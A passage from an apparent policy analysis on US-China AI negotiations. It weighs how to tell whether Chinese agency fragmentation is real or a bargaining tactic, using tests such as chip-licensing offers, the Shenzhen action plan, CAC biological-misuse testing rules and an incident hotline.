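Internal documents would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether the fragmentation is real or a tactic, especially the Geneva delegation's written instructions and any objections from the ministries. Outsiders are unlikely to see either for decades. Until then, the most useful evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different behaviour.

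A better American offer, such as licensing more advanced chips in return for a specific test of biological risks, could help show whether the fragmentation is real. If a Chinese delegate who had claimed to lack authority returned two weeks later with full authority to negotiate, the earlier claim was probably a tactic or a sign of low interest. If Xi publicly supported the bargain and the ministries were still arguing six months later, the divisions would be real. However, Washington shows no sign of making such an offer.

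The action plan that Xi and Trump agreed to draw up in Shenzhen will provide some evidence sooner. According to Xinhua, Xi said at the meeting that the key to keeping up the momentum was to take concrete action on what the two leaders had agreed. A plan that gave named Chinese bodies deadlines on AI would suggest that the leadership wanted results and expected its agencies to deliver them. Another general statement would be harder to interpret.

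Beijing could also tie its own hands in a way that helped the Americans. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how Schelling's idea became a way for governments to make promises believable, by ensuring that breaking them would have severe consequences. If the CAC published a rule that no frontier model could pass its filing system without a test for biological misuse, China could not quietly drop the promise later.

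The incident channel is the easiest way to test whether the fragmentation is real. Staffing it would cost China almost nothing and would not slow down any company, so neither a bargaining tactic nor a lack of interest in limits on AI would explain a long delay very well. Washington could name its own office, announce it publicly and ask to make a practice call at night. If nobody in Beijing could answer with authority after several months, the most likely reason would be that the agencies had not agreed which of them should take the call.
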